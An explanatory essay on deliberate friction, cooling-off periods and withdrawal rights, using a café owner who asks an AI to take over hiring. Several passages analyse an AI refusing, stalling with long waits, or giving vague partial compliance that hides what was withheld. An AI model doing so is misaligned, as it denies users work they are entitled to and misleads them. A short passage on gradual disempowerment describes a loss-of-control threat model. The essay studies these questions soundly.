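# Deliberate friction and cooling-off periods: slowing consequential choices instead of refusing them

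## What deliberate friction is, and how it differs from refusing

Deliberate friction is a delay, extra step or limit added to slow a choice without forbidding it. Governments use it in consumer law and gun sales. Messaging and social media companies use it against rumours, and AI developers have begun to build it into chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions). People can still do what they set out to do, but it takes longer or requires another click.

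Suppose the owner of a small chain of cafés writes to an AI system: from today, take over all our hiring decisions. The system can read the applications inbox and send email. Its possible responses run from serving her to refusing her:

1. Full compliance. The system reads the applications, picks people and sends the offers.
2. Compliance with a warning. It does the same, but the reply mentions that automated hiring can go wrong. Nothing waits for the owner to read this.
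3. Compliance after a delay or an extra step. The system agrees to the whole job, but the handover starts tomorrow, or starts once the owner has written down what she looks for in a barista, or each offer sits in a queue until she approves it.
4. Partial compliance. It sorts and summarises the applications and tells the owner that the picks are hers.
5. Outright refusal. It declines to do any part of the job.

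Most of these differ in how much of the job gets done. With a delay, the owner gets everything she asked for, and only the timing or the path changes. Research on how chatbots turn people down has mostly looked at how much of a request to fulfil. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that offers something related, partial compliance and full compliance, but not delayed compliance. In the study, 480 people read chatbot replies to sample questions and rated each one straight away. Each question came with a harmless or a malicious reason for asking it, and every participant saw both kinds. Participants preferred full compliance whichever reason was given. Among the other replies, partial compliance did best, cutting negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

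I would not carry that number over to the café owner.

In that study, partial compliance means a deliberately vague reply that doesn't disclose that anything was held back, whereas the owner above knows exactly which half of the job she still has to do. Also, the participants rated replies to scenarios the researchers gave them, and had no vacancy of their own to fill.

Refusals vary too. Earlier studies summarised in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that people rate a brief denial as more frustrating and less useful than one that explains or redirects. And a refusal by one system seldom ends the attempt. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of 22 participants on AI refusals in creative writing, counted a refusal as accepted when the writer was willing to reflect on it instead of getting round it, for example by opening a different AI system, and found that acceptance came in degrees.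 A refusal might therefore delay the café owner only for the minute it takes to switch services, which looks a lot like friction. The difference is that a system that adds friction will still do the whole job, while one that refuses does none of it.

### Five forms and two questions

Deliberate friction comes in five main forms. They differ in whether they act before or after the person commits to a choice, and in whether they affect the person's thinking or the number of actions. A person commits at the point when the choice will take effect unless they act to undo it.

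| Form | What it is | Before or after commitment? | Thinking or volume? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal right | A period in which a buyer may cancel without giving a reason | After | Thinking |
| Waiting period | A fixed delay before a person can complete or use what they have chosen | Before | Thinking |
| Prompt | A message just before an act, asking the person to read, check or reconsider | Before | Thinking |
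| Limit | A cap on how much a person can do at once, such as how many chats can receive a forwarded message | Before | Volume |
| Confirmation step | A point at which an AI agent stops until a person approves a stated action | Before the action, but after delegation | Thinking |

Whether friction comes before or after a commitment determines what happens to people who do nothing. A buyer who doesn't use a withdrawal right keeps the purchase, while a café owner who ignores a confirmation step hires nobody. A waiting period can work either way. Inertia favours the sale if a gun shop hands over the gun automatically when the days are up, and works against it if the customer has to come back for the gun.

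It can be hard to tell whether friction works by making people think or just by making an action more laborious. A limit on forwarding works even if senders give it no thought, because it makes mass forwarding laborious. A prompt is supposed to make people think, but any extra step also makes some people drop out. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) gives the example of the CAPTCHA, the small puzzle a website sets to check that a visitor is human, which makes some visitors give up. So a fall in purchases after a waiting period is introduced doesn't by itself show that anybody reflected, since some buyers may only have got bored.

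Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, and Susan Benesch, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also offer six questions for describing any such measure: what the source of the friction is, what it does to the people who meet it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies, and who decides. They work through the example of a speed bump, but the questions fit a one-day delay on the hiring request just as well. The source of the friction is a clock. The owner may use the day to think, or may lose patience. The software produces the delay by holding back the first offer, and the purpose is to let her work out which hiring decisions she wants to keep. The delay applies when somebody tries to hand over a whole class of decisions at once. The AI company decides all this, and I expect an owner would object to that.

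### Sludge, bans and fallen branches

Frischmann and Benesch do not count a branch that falls across a road in a storm as friction in design. It slows cars much as a speed bump does, but nobody put it there for a purpose. They treat potholes similarly, since a pothole may calm traffic but reflects neglect. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that answers slowly because its servers are busy. A user might reconsider a decision while waiting, but nobody chose the length of the wait to suit that decision, and engineers will remove the delay as soon as they can.

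A ban takes the option away, but it can be hard to tell apart from friction because enforcing a ban can also slow people down. A sobriety checkpoint, for example, delays every driver in order to stop the drunk ones. Frischmann and Benesch credit the legal scholar Mark Lemley with distinguishing measures that slow everyone to enforce a prohibition on a few, such as checkpoints and age checks, from delays meant to make people reflect. Delays for reflection are not intended to stop anyone who has thought it over and still wants to go ahead. Here, deliberate friction means these delays, plus limits on volume that don't rule out any particular act.

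Sludge is friction that serves the party imposing it at the expense of the person slowed. The economist Richard Thaler used the word in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) for "nudging for evil". A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, he later identified two features of sludge, friction and bad intentions. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* uses the word more broadly, for any intervention that deters an action by adding friction, which would make a graphic health warning on a cigarette packet sludge. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a measure, and asking who gains is easier than proving bad intentions.

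Frischmann's example is the iPhone's location setting. Turning tracking on took one touch, while turning it off took a touch, a warning message and a second touch on red text. An AI agent might ask for the same general kind of confirmation before sending money, so you can't identify sludge from the screen alone. The sign of sludge here is that the friction was only on the path towards privacy. Frischmann thinks the design steers people towards constant tracking, but he grants that it may also save users some effort, and he doesn't classify it as deceptive. (Apple has since added prompts before individual apps can get location data.) The café owner can also check which choice the friction slows. An AI company that makes her pause before she delegates her hiring is giving up some business, but it's sludge if the company makes her confirm three times before she can take the hiring back.

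### A wait that amounts to a refusal

Suppose the system agrees to take over the hiring in ninety days, but the owner needs twelve people for a summer season that starts in three weeks. This is technically friction, since the option stays open, but in practice the system has refused her. The same wait would only irritate an owner who is planning a permanent change to her hiring. Whether a delay amounts to a refusal depends on what the person wanted and when they needed it, not only on the length of the wait.

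Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried making people wait a long time for each chatbot reply. They dropped the idea because the lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling punitive, though they thought the same delay might suit a tool meant to get people off a distracting app. They also rejected designs that shook the text, scrambled its capital letters or swapped nouns for symbols, which left the whole answer visible but nearly useless. They considered friction productive when it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's answer, and unproductive when it merely makes things harder.

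A measure that adds friction for most people can also block a few entirely, and a designer who checks only the average user will miss this. Frischmann and Benesch point out that CAPTCHAs can shut out people with visual or cognitive disabilities, and that speed bumps delay ambulances.

A service may also choose a ninety-day wait because it expects owners to give up. This is worse for the owner than a plain refusal, which would have let her look elsewhere on the first day. The vague replies in the study by Zheng and colleagues have the same fault. A reasonable test is whether the wait ends on a date the person knows from the start, and whether what they asked for is still worth having on that date. If either condition fails, the wait counts as a refusal.

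### From "make it easy" to friction by design

For a long time, designers treated friction as something to get rid of. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) recounts how research on human-computer interaction established fast response as a core principle of usability. Behavioural policy adopted similar advice to "make it easy". The standard example of the result is Amazon's One-Click button, which *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes as removing useful pause points from shopping. The "I agree" button did something similar to contracts. Frischmann and Benesch argue that it makes reading the terms irrational, since nobody has time to read them all and the only alternative is to go without the service.

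Offline, laws have long imposed friction by requiring permits for marches, identity checks at bars and warnings on packets. The argument for bringing it to computing picked up in 2013, when the computer scientist Moshe Vardi compared his field to a mechanical engineer who wants to eliminate all friction, a goal anyone would think insane. The legal scholar William McGeveran argued for the right amount of friction the same year. In 2018 Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger published *Re-Engineering Humanity*, about how seamless technology shapes the people who use it. Justin Kosslyn, of Alphabet's security unit Jigsaw, meanwhile called for an end to the "groupthink bias against friction" in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *The Internet Needs More Friction*.

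Frischmann first called his proposal "friction-by-design". He changed it to "friction-in-design" after the law professor Paul Ohm warned that people would read it like "privacy-by-design" and wrongly take friction to be the goal, as privacy is there. In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview about AI, Frischmann says that the purpose of slowing down is to give people time to think and notice alternatives, and that nobody wants a speed bump every five yards. His more recent article with Vardi, which Jotwell reviewed, applies the idea to digital contracts.

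Most of this is argument about what people need to flourish, and the evidence lagged behind. Frischmann and Benesch say they are "groping in the dark" because companies test prompts and warnings privately and seldom publish the results. Experiments with AI systems have started to fill the gap. Chen and Gero found 73 friction designs in 24 papers from the past five years. Most of the designs asked the user to contribute something, restricted access or changed what the system showed. The aim has also shifted a little. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) defines "productive friction" as constraints that support engagement, reflection or the user's control over the work, and it focuses less on impulsive purchases than on people who let the AI do their thinking.

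### What refusing costs when there is another service

The larger version of that worry is gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and judgement. As AI replaces that work, institutions rely less on people, and votes and consumer choices lose influence too. Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't. They expect businesses to hand over hiring decisions, among others. The loss of influence then spreads from one area to another, since companies that profit from automation can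 use the money to shape politics. In the extreme case, they see an effectively irreversible loss of control.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' forecast leaves out people's resistance. In his reading, it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, whereas societies facing new technology have usually argued, organised and pushed back. That is a fair complaint about the forecast, but it doesn't help a café owner, or the company whose AI she uses, decide what to do about this request.

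Refusing is the obvious way for an AI system to keep people in charge of their own decisions, but people can switch to a system that doesn't refuse. If one system won't take over a business owner's hiring and another will, the owner switches, the hiring is still automated, and the company that offered the first system loses a customer. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar problem with legal limits on AI, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They call such limits mostly stopgaps.

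People place hope in friction because it sacrifices less than refusing does. The owner might put up with a day's delay where she would have walked away from a refusal, and she might use the day to decide that she wants to keep the final interview. Either hope could fail on its own. She could wait out the day and then hand over everything, or she could leave because of the delay even though she would have benefited from it. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers working with AI, has an example of the second problem. One participant copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, and rejected friction outright when the researchers introduced it. The study concludes that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it, though a few designers are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

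## Choosing which decisions to slow, and why

A designer needs to know what should happen during a delay before deciding how long it should last. One day might let a café owner calm down, or let her managers learn of her plan and object, but a design that suits one of these aims can be useless for the other. A delay can improve a choice in at least five ways: a passing emotion wears off, the person notices something she had overlooked, outside pressure lifts, missing information arrives, or people affected by the choice learn of it.

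### Five things a wait can do

The usual account of passing emotion comes from the economist George Loewenstein, whose *Out of Control* (1996) uses "visceral factors" for states such as hunger, craving, anger, fear and pain. These states feel good or (usually) bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants particular things. People handle mild ones sensibly, as when someone who is a bit sleepy leaves work early, but stronger ones crowd out almost every other goal. People in this "hot" state want immediate relief from the feeling and care less about anyone else. Their choice remains after the feeling fades and they return to a "cold" state.

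Loewenstein adds that people underweight the visceral factors they will feel later, and even those they felt in the past. An angry person doesn't usually see the anger as a reason to wait, and a calm one sees little reason to arrange a delay in advance. This is the main argument for having someone else provide the delay.

This mechanism applies when the feeling behind a decision will fade well before the consequences do. Economists have tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60–80% when they answered after about ten minutes. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, a large internet experiment, tested a 24-hour wait, which reduced rejections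 when players bargained over lottery tickets for several large prizes. When they bargained over cash, rejections were more common to begin with and remained so a day later.

The cash players may have had a settled view that the offer was unfair, which waiting wouldn't change, or the stakes may have been too low for them to bother reconsidering. Either way, a longer wait isn't reliably better. These experiments also don't show that accepting is the right choice, since a player might sincerely prefer getting nothing to being short-changed. They show that time changes some decisions, but not that it improves them.

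A wait can also help people who are calm but haven't thought about their choice. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) had people wait between learning their options and choosing, and the wait made their choices substantially less short-sighted. They report that present bias (extra weight on whatever is available right now) can't explain this. The immediate option is still immediate after the wait and should be just as tempting, so the time to think seems to have mattered.

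*When Does Past Trauma Matter for Present Decision-making?* reports an experiment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which people received an asset that grew in value over time. Those who had directly experienced violence in the Congolese wars were more likely than others to cash it in for its minimum value when they could do so on the day they received it. The difference disappeared when everyone had to wait overnight first.

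For inattention in the narrower sense, an interruption helps more than extra time. Suppose the café owner is about to send a rejection email to all 200 applicants when she meant to send it to 20. She would recognise the mistake as soon as she looked, which is the sign of this kind of inattention. Showing her the number 200 would fix it in a second, while a silent 24-hour delay would help only if something made her look again. Interruptions stop working if they come too often, because people learn to click through them.

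Outside pressure often works by deliberately producing a hot state. Loewenstein observes that car dealers, estate agents, con men and cults all insist on immediate action, presumably because they know that feelings subside. A deadline set by someone who gains from it is a sign of this pressure. *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a review by the Australian state's regulator, Consumer Affairs Victoria, also counts physical circumstances as pressure, such as being unable to walk away. At the time, Victoria's withdrawal right for doorstep sales also covered sales at the seller's own premises if the buyer depended on the seller for transport.

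Delay doesn't help someone much if the pressure continues throughout it, for example because her husband is the one pressing her, or because the seller rings every evening until the period runs out. It also adds little if she has already had plenty of time away from the seller. Contracts for retirement villages and building work take a long time to negotiate, and Consumer Affairs Victoria found that people who want to pull out do so before they sign, so hardly anyone uses the cooling-off period.

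Delay helps with missing information only if the person will get that information before the delay ends. Three days may be enough for a mechanic to look over a used car, but not to reveal a gearbox that will fail in the sixth month. A designer should name the missing fact and say how the person will get it. The café owner could spend her day running the AI system on last year's applications and comparing its picks with the people she hired. If the system already has the relevant fact, it should tell her instead of making her wait.

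Delaying a decision can give other people useful notice, even if the person choosing never changes her mind. Marriage banns are an old example. The priest announces the wedding in church beforehand so that anyone who knows of a legal obstacle can come forward. This reason for delay applies when a decision may also harm somebody else who can do something about it in the time available. A branch manager who hears today that software will start choosing his staff tomorrow can at least phone the owner. If nobody tells him, the same delay does nothing for him. Notice can also do harm, for example if an abusive partner learns that somebody is planning to leave.

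### Who gains and who waits

Some useful friction prompts people to act instead of holding them back. Chen and Schmidt's *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* classifies positive friction along two axes. One runs from inhibiting action to stimulating it, and the other runs from serving a goal the person already has to showing her possibilities she hadn't considered. The paper illustrates the four resulting types with AI products.

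| Type | What the friction does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving me from myself | Curbs an impulse that conflicts with the person's own goal | A note under ChatGPT's input box encouraging users to verify information |
| Questioning assumptions | Interrupts behaviour on autopilot | Grammarly highlighting gendered pronouns in AI-assisted writing |
| Stimulating action | Makes the person do something she might skip | Tesla's Autosteer requiring hands on the wheel |
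| Deprioritising efficiency | Gives up speed for some other value | Rules that academic authors explain what AI contributed |

The types overlap. Chen and Schmidt classify X's "Read before you post" feature as self-control, and a tool from Google's Jigsaw that asks people to reconsider harmful comments as stimulating action. Both interrupt people just before they post. A measure's type is therefore a poor guide to whether it will work, and the five mechanisms are a better one.

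The model is more useful for deciding whom to slow. Chen and Schmidt point out that X's feature affects people who reshare and reply, but not the people who write harmful posts or the algorithms that promote them. They contrast it with a challenge in which X shared the code of its image-cropping algorithm and invited hackers to look for biases, which put the friction on the company's own engineers. An AI company worried about automated hiring could likewise delay the release of its own hiring feature instead of delaying each café owner who asks for it.

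A delay affects everybody, including people who weren't making a mistake. Asymmetric paternalism addresses this problem. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, favour rules that do a lot of good for people who are making an error and little or no harm to everyone else. Camerer had made the argument for cooling-off periods a few years earlier, in a passage that Consumer Affairs Victoria quotes. He argued that impulsive buyers gain a lot and everybody else loses an unnecessary three days, so even conservatives who resist state intervention should like the idea. A designer doesn't have to know which buyers are impulsive, but she does have to check that the harm to the others is small.

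Economists have also justified cooling-off periods without assuming that anyone is irrational. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (2012) summarises this literature, which includes Rekaiti and Van den Bergh's 2000 article on cooling-off periods. It credits the periods with moderating the abuse of market power, easing the problem of hidden characteristics and promoting consumer choice. A doorstep salesman faces no competition during his visit, and a right to cancel lets the buyer compare his price with others. It also lets her find out things about the product that only the seller knew when she signed.

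These benefits have to be weighed against the burdens on both buyers and sellers. Consumer Affairs Victoria counts delayed transactions, administration and moral hazard, meaning that buyers behave differently because they can back out. For example, somebody might buy a dress, wear it to a wedding and return it. A waiting period delays every buyer, whereas a withdrawal right may let the buyer have the goods at once but puts more of the burden on the seller.

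### What makes a decision worth slowing

Only high-stakes decisions are worth slowing, because a day's delay is about as burdensome for a trivial choice as for an important one. If the café owner orders too much milk, she wastes some milk, but if she signs a ten-year lease on a fifth café in a fit of enthusiasm, she could lose the other four.

Irreversibility matters for a related reason. Loewenstein opens his paper with a line from Proust about how passing states of mind lead us into irrevocable decisions. If the owner could cancel the lease for free the next morning, a withdrawal right would protect her without making anyone wait. The argument for a delay before commitment is strongest where no such right is possible.

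The argument for delay is stronger still when a choice could harm others, because they never agreed to the risk and the person choosing may not count their losses. The delay is then no longer only for that person's own good, which answers part of the complaint about paternalism.

We should also know how often people regret a choice before slowing it. Slowing a momentous, permanent choice that few people regret would mostly annoy those who were right the first time. Consumer Affairs Victoria's criteria are, in effect, ways to guess this rate in advance. The regulator expects the most benefit where little time passes between first contact and signature, where buyers are under pressure or temporarily emotional, and where they are likely to change their minds or learn something new during the period. Counting actual reversals in a trial is more reliable than asking people afterwards, since someone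 stuck with a lease has a motive to persuade herself that she likes it.

Finally, the cost of waiting has to be tolerable, including for the people it hurts most.

### The break-even rule

These criteria fit into a short calculation. Call the share of people who change their minds because of the delay q. Call the loss that each of them avoids b, and the cost of waiting per person c. If N people face the delay, the total gain is N × q × b and the total cost is N × c. N cancels out, so the delay pays when

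q × b > c.

Suppose a delay applies to 1,000 people, with q = 4%, b = 500 and c = 5 in any currency. Forty people change their minds and each avoid a loss of 500, for a total gain of 20,000. Waiting costs the 1,000 people 5,000 in total, so the net gain is 15,000. The delay would break even at q = c / b = 5 / 500 = 1%, or ten changed minds per 1,000 people.

In this framework, high stakes, irreversibility and harm to others all raise b. If each of the forty also spares somebody else a loss of 100, b rises to 600 and the break-even share falls to about 0.8%.

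It is easy to overestimate q by counting everyone who drops out. Some of them would have changed their minds without the delay. Others give up because the delay is tedious, and lose something they would have been glad to have. Suppose 30 of the 40 dropouts are in this second group and each misses out on something worth 200. The delay then prevents losses of 10 × 500 = 5,000 and causes losses of 30 × 200 = 6,000, so it does net harm even before counting the cost of waiting, although the measured q is still 4%. A designer therefore needs to find out why people dropped out, for instance by offering them the same choice again a month later.

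Surveys can also mislead when they count people rather than contracts. Consumer Affairs Victoria estimated that about 8% of Victorian consumers had used a cooling-off right in the previous two years. Most people sign more than one contract in that time, so 8% isn't the q for any particular kind of sale.

The rule can also undercount the benefit. The regulator expects cooling-off periods to be worth more where they change how traders behave. A seller who knows that bullied customers will cancel has less reason to bully them. Cancellations may then be rare because the measure is working, and a designer who sees a low q could scrap the measure by mistake. To find out, she would need to compare complaints or sales before and after the measure, or in places with and without it.

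People who leave for a service with no delay also bear some of the delay's burden but get none of its protection.

### When the average hides an emergency

An average cost of 5 can describe very different groups of people. The table keeps b at 500 and changes only who pays what.

| Who waits | Cost per person | Total cost | Break-even q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 people, all alike | 5 | 5,000 | 1% |
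| 900 people who hardly mind | 2 | 1,800 | 0.4% |
| 100 people for whom it is a nuisance | 32 | 3,200 | 6.4% |
| 990 ordinary cases and 10 emergencies | 5, or 2,000 in an emergency | 24,950 | about 5% |

The groups of 900 and 100 add up to the same 1,000 people and the same total cost as the first row. If 4% of each group change their minds, the delay passes easily overall and for the 900 but fails for the 100. The 100 might be people with hourly jobs who lose a shift to come back a second time, or people who live three hours from the shop. The total doesn't show that the delay burdens them to protect other people.

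Emergencies can make a delay do more harm than good. If ten people in a thousand each lose 2,000 by having to wait, the total loss rises to 24,950, which exceeds the gain of 20,000. If the designer exempts them, the loss falls to 4,950, and the delay is worthwhile again for everyone else.

Con men tell their victims that there is an emergency. If victims can skip a cooling-off period by saying the decision is urgent, con men will tell them to say so, and the exemption will remove protection from the people who need it most. Designers therefore can't use urgency alone to decide whether to waive the delay or insist on it. It helps to ask who says the decision is urgent and whether the reason can be checked. A homeowner can easily photograph a burst pipe, but usually only the seller's word supports the claim that an investment closes at midnight.

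Another option is a short pause that nobody can skip, followed by a longer one that people can waive. Victoria used a version of this for car repairs after an accident. The owner could cancel the repair agreement within three working days of signing, and could waive that right in writing only after one day had passed. This let the car be repaired sooner while still giving the owner a night away from the repairer. Even a one-day pause is too long for someone who needs money for medicine that night.

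### The objection from autonomy

This arithmetic might annoy a competent adult who has already made up her mind. John Stuart Mill held that people know their own interests better than outsiders do. The café owner knows her cash flow, her staff and how long she has been thinking about the lease, which the designer does not. By making her wait, the designer treats her as someone who might not mean what she says.

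The objection is more serious for intimate decisions. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experimental study, lists the waits that governments impose before abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption, as well as gun purchases. According to the study, these waits all separate the choice from the action, which leaves time to back out. But many people will have spent weeks deciding before they go to a clinic or court, and a waiting period that starts on arrival does not count that time. A government can also use a delay to discourage a choice it disapproves of, in which case the delay serves the government's purposes rather than the person's.

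The standard reply is that the choice stays open. Sunstein says in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that he and Thaler regard nudges as libertarian for this reason. He adds that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", which rules out a delay designed to impose someone else's values. He has also answered Mill directly in *The New York Review of Books*, arguing that people can be unrealistically optimistic about their own risks and that an outsider may know the probabilities better than they do.

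This answer to Mill justifies telling people the probabilities, but not making them wait once they've heard them. To justify the wait, the designer needs one of the other mechanisms, such as a hot state or a pushy seller. The claim that the choice stays open is also only partly true, as when an owner who needs summer staff has to wait ninety days. Defenders of nudges are right that no design is neutral and that somebody chose the fast checkout too, but a careful buyer can take her time at a fast checkout, while a buyer in a hurry can't speed up a mandatory delay.

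Public support for cooling-off periods doesn't settle the matter either. In Consumer Affairs Victoria's survey, 91% of consumers called them an important safety net, but they were judging withdrawal rights, which place little burden on a buyer who never uses them. To apply Sunstein's test to a waiting period, a designer should ask the people who waited and then went ahead, because they bore the delay without benefiting from it. If most of them think the wait was reasonable, the objection is much weaker.

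Letting people set their own delays would avoid the objection almost entirely. But calm people underestimate how they will feel later, as Loewenstein pointed out, so the people who need a delay may not sign up for it. A compromise is to turn the delay on by default and let anyone remove it, with the removal taking effect only after one more wait of the same length. An owner who dislikes the one-day pause on her hiring requests could remove it by waiting one more day. If she tries to turn it off at midnight because she is furious with a manager, it will still be in place in the morning.

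## A right to withdraw after buying

A withdrawal right lets buyers who regret a purchase cancel it, but they have to act to do so. Few seem to, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the right useless.

### From signature to refund

Suppose a salesman visits an American homeowner on a Monday evening, and she signs a contract for $8,000 of new windows at her kitchen table. Her right to withdraw works in five steps.

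1. Contract. Her signature makes the sale. She doesn't have to do anything else to get her windows.
2. Notice. The salesman gives her a written statement that she may cancel. Some states also make him tell her aloud.
3. Clock. She has until midnight on Thursday, the third business day after she signed. A seller who skips the notice often gives the buyer more time. In Victoria in 2009, the ten days for a doorstep sale became six months.
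4. Cancellation. She tells the seller in writing that she is cancelling. If she says nothing, the sale stands.
5. Refund. The seller returns her money and she returns anything she has received. Some laws let the seller keep a little. A Victorian builder could keep $100 plus expenses, and an EU buyer may owe something if she has used the goods more than she needed to in order to check them.

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014) describes the two main American rules, which both allow three business days to withdraw, while the EU allows two weeks.

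| Right | What it covers | Time to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US door-to-door rule | Sales at the buyer's home and certain other places | Three business days from signing |
| US right to rescind home-secured loans | Many loans that give the lender a claim on the borrower's home, but not the mortgage that bought it | Until midnight on the third business day after the deal closes or the borrower gets the required disclosures, whichever is later |
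| EU right of withdrawal | Sales at a distance, such as online, and away from the trader's premises | 14 days, counted from delivery if the buyer ordered goods |

The loan rule also covers many building jobs, because state laws often give a contractor an automatic claim on the house. If the borrower cancels, that claim becomes void.

### How the delay ended up after the signature

The American rules copy a British one. In 1962 the Molony Committee on consumer protection proposed a cooling-off period for hire purchase, in which the buyer takes the goods and pays in instalments. The committee found the idea "novel and not inherently attractive", because it believed responsible adults should be free to make a bargain on the spot. But it thought that the buyers who needed protection were usually ignorant and credulous, and the sellers unscrupulous. Parliament adopted the idea in the Hire Purchase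 Act of 1964. Michigan passed its own law in 1965, and other states followed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, held hearings in 1971, and its door-to-door rule took effect in 1974.

Supporters were worried about high-pressure selling. Maryland's attorney general showed Congress a script for selling a camera and its accessories. The salesman first quoted $9.97 a year for fifteen years. He then said that customers disliked dragging out such a small sum, and asked whether the family could send $9.97 a month instead, which would settle everything in fifteen months. It's harder to get a salesman out of the living room than to walk out of a shop, but a family might well see through the pitch by the next morning.

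Congress nearly required the delay for home-secured loans to come before signing. Representative Cahill proposed that lenders hand over their disclosures at least three days before the deal, and the House agreed without debate. Negotiators from the House and Senate then changed this to a right to cancel within three days afterwards, without giving a reason in their report. As a result, a borrower who decides against the loan has to cancel one she has already taken, whereas under Cahill's version she could have read the terms and not turned up to sign.

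Even at the 1971 hearings, witnesses disagreed about whether such rights worked. The president of Maryland's consumers association said the association had received no complaints about home sales since the state's law took effect. But a witness from the Michigan Consumer Council, whose state also had a law, said that only 7 of the 68 people who had complained to the council about door-to-door sales had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. The Michigan figure doesn't measure what share of all unhappy buyers cancelled, because those who cancelled without trouble had no reason to complain.

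### What sellers report

Jeff Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University who had taught these laws for over 25 years, wondered whether they helped anyone. In 2010 his research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a right to cancel. Of the 200 that answered questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right. Most were home-improvement contractors and the rest were gyms. Pure door-to-door sellers had become too rare to survey. In total, the businesses had given out at least 162,546 notices.

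About 35% of sellers said that their buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Only 3% reported that 10% or more of their buyers cancelled.

Sovern also asked whether sellers mentioned the right in conversation. Among the 51 who never did, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of the 106 who did, a statistically significant difference. The conversation may not account for all of it, because many sellers chose whether to mention the right, and a contractor who reads the contract aloud may also be easier to cancel on. One seller deliberately didn't mention the right, saying that doing so might prompt a cancellation.

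The comparison also depends a little on how Sovern coded vague answers. He reports that 43% of the sellers who mentioned the right had a cancellation rate of at least 1%, compared with about 20% of those who didn't. But eleven sellers, all in the group that mentioned the right, gave answers like "very few", which he counted as 1% to 5%. If they meant less than 1%, the 43% would fall to about 33%. The gap would shrink but remain, and the figures for sellers with no cancellations wouldn't change.

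Of those who answered, 65% said the right had cost them nothing and 18% said it had cost them very little. In the 1960s, Amway's general counsel had told Congress that such a law would lead to the "total destruction of our industry". In a 1981 survey of direct-selling executives for the FTC, about half reported costs, such as printing and extra staff, but many of them remembered having to set the system up. A right that customers hardly use will hardly cost anything, so the low cost in 2010 isn't a separate point in the right's favour.

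Surveying sellers also has drawbacks. Nine in ten of the businesses didn't take part, and those that bully their customers had the most reason to refuse. Fourteen respondents volunteered that other firms used high-pressure tactics or that customers had complained of them. Respondents gave their figures from memory, and the results count sellers rather than contracts, so a contractor with a dozen customers counts as much as one with thousands. Most importantly, sellers don't know about the customers who wanted to cancel but didn't realize they could.

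Another 1981 survey for the FTC questioned more than 1,400 consumers, and none of those who had bought from door-to-door or similar sellers had used the right. But very few were unhappy, and about 82% said the goods had arrived after the three days were up, too late to cancel over a fault found after delivery. Sovern said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* that the right does little good if a company can keep the problem hidden until the right expires.

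### Where people do cancel

Consumer Affairs Victoria's 2009 review found that buyers used the right much more often. Researchers phoned 1,500 people and interviewed 22 traders and 32 consumers in depth. In the previous two years, 43% of Victorians had bought something with a cooling-off period and 8% had cancelled in time, which is nearly one in five of the buyers. At first 19% of Victorians said they had cancelled, but the researchers counted only the cases that met the legal conditions. Even allowing for people who signed several contracts, Sovern's sellers seem to have had a different kind of customer or product.

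The product probably explains much of the difference. Gas and electricity made up 59% of the contracts that Victorians cancelled, and four in five cancellations followed a phone call or a visit from a salesperson. A household can cancel a switch of electricity supplier without losing power, while a homeowner who cancels an order for new windows has to start looking for a contractor again.

Buyers in Victoria also had longer to change their minds, usually ten days for doorstep and phone sales. Almost half of those who cancelled did so within three days, so the rest would have missed the American deadline unless they had acted sooner.

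### Why buyers keep what they regret

Some buyers don't cancel because they like what they bought. For the others, there are several explanations, and each calls for a different fix.

People value a thing more once they own it. Sovern describes an experiment in which the economist Jack Knetsch randomly gave people either a coffee mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About nine in ten people in each group kept what they had. The homeowner's windows haven't been installed during the three days, but people can feel they own something before they have it. In another experiment, people who received a coupon for one of several options immediately liked that option more.

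People also like to be consistent. Someone who has just signed an $8,000 contract would prefer to believe she is sensible about money, and cancelling would mean admitting a mistake. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that some sales companies responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves, since people stand by what they have written.

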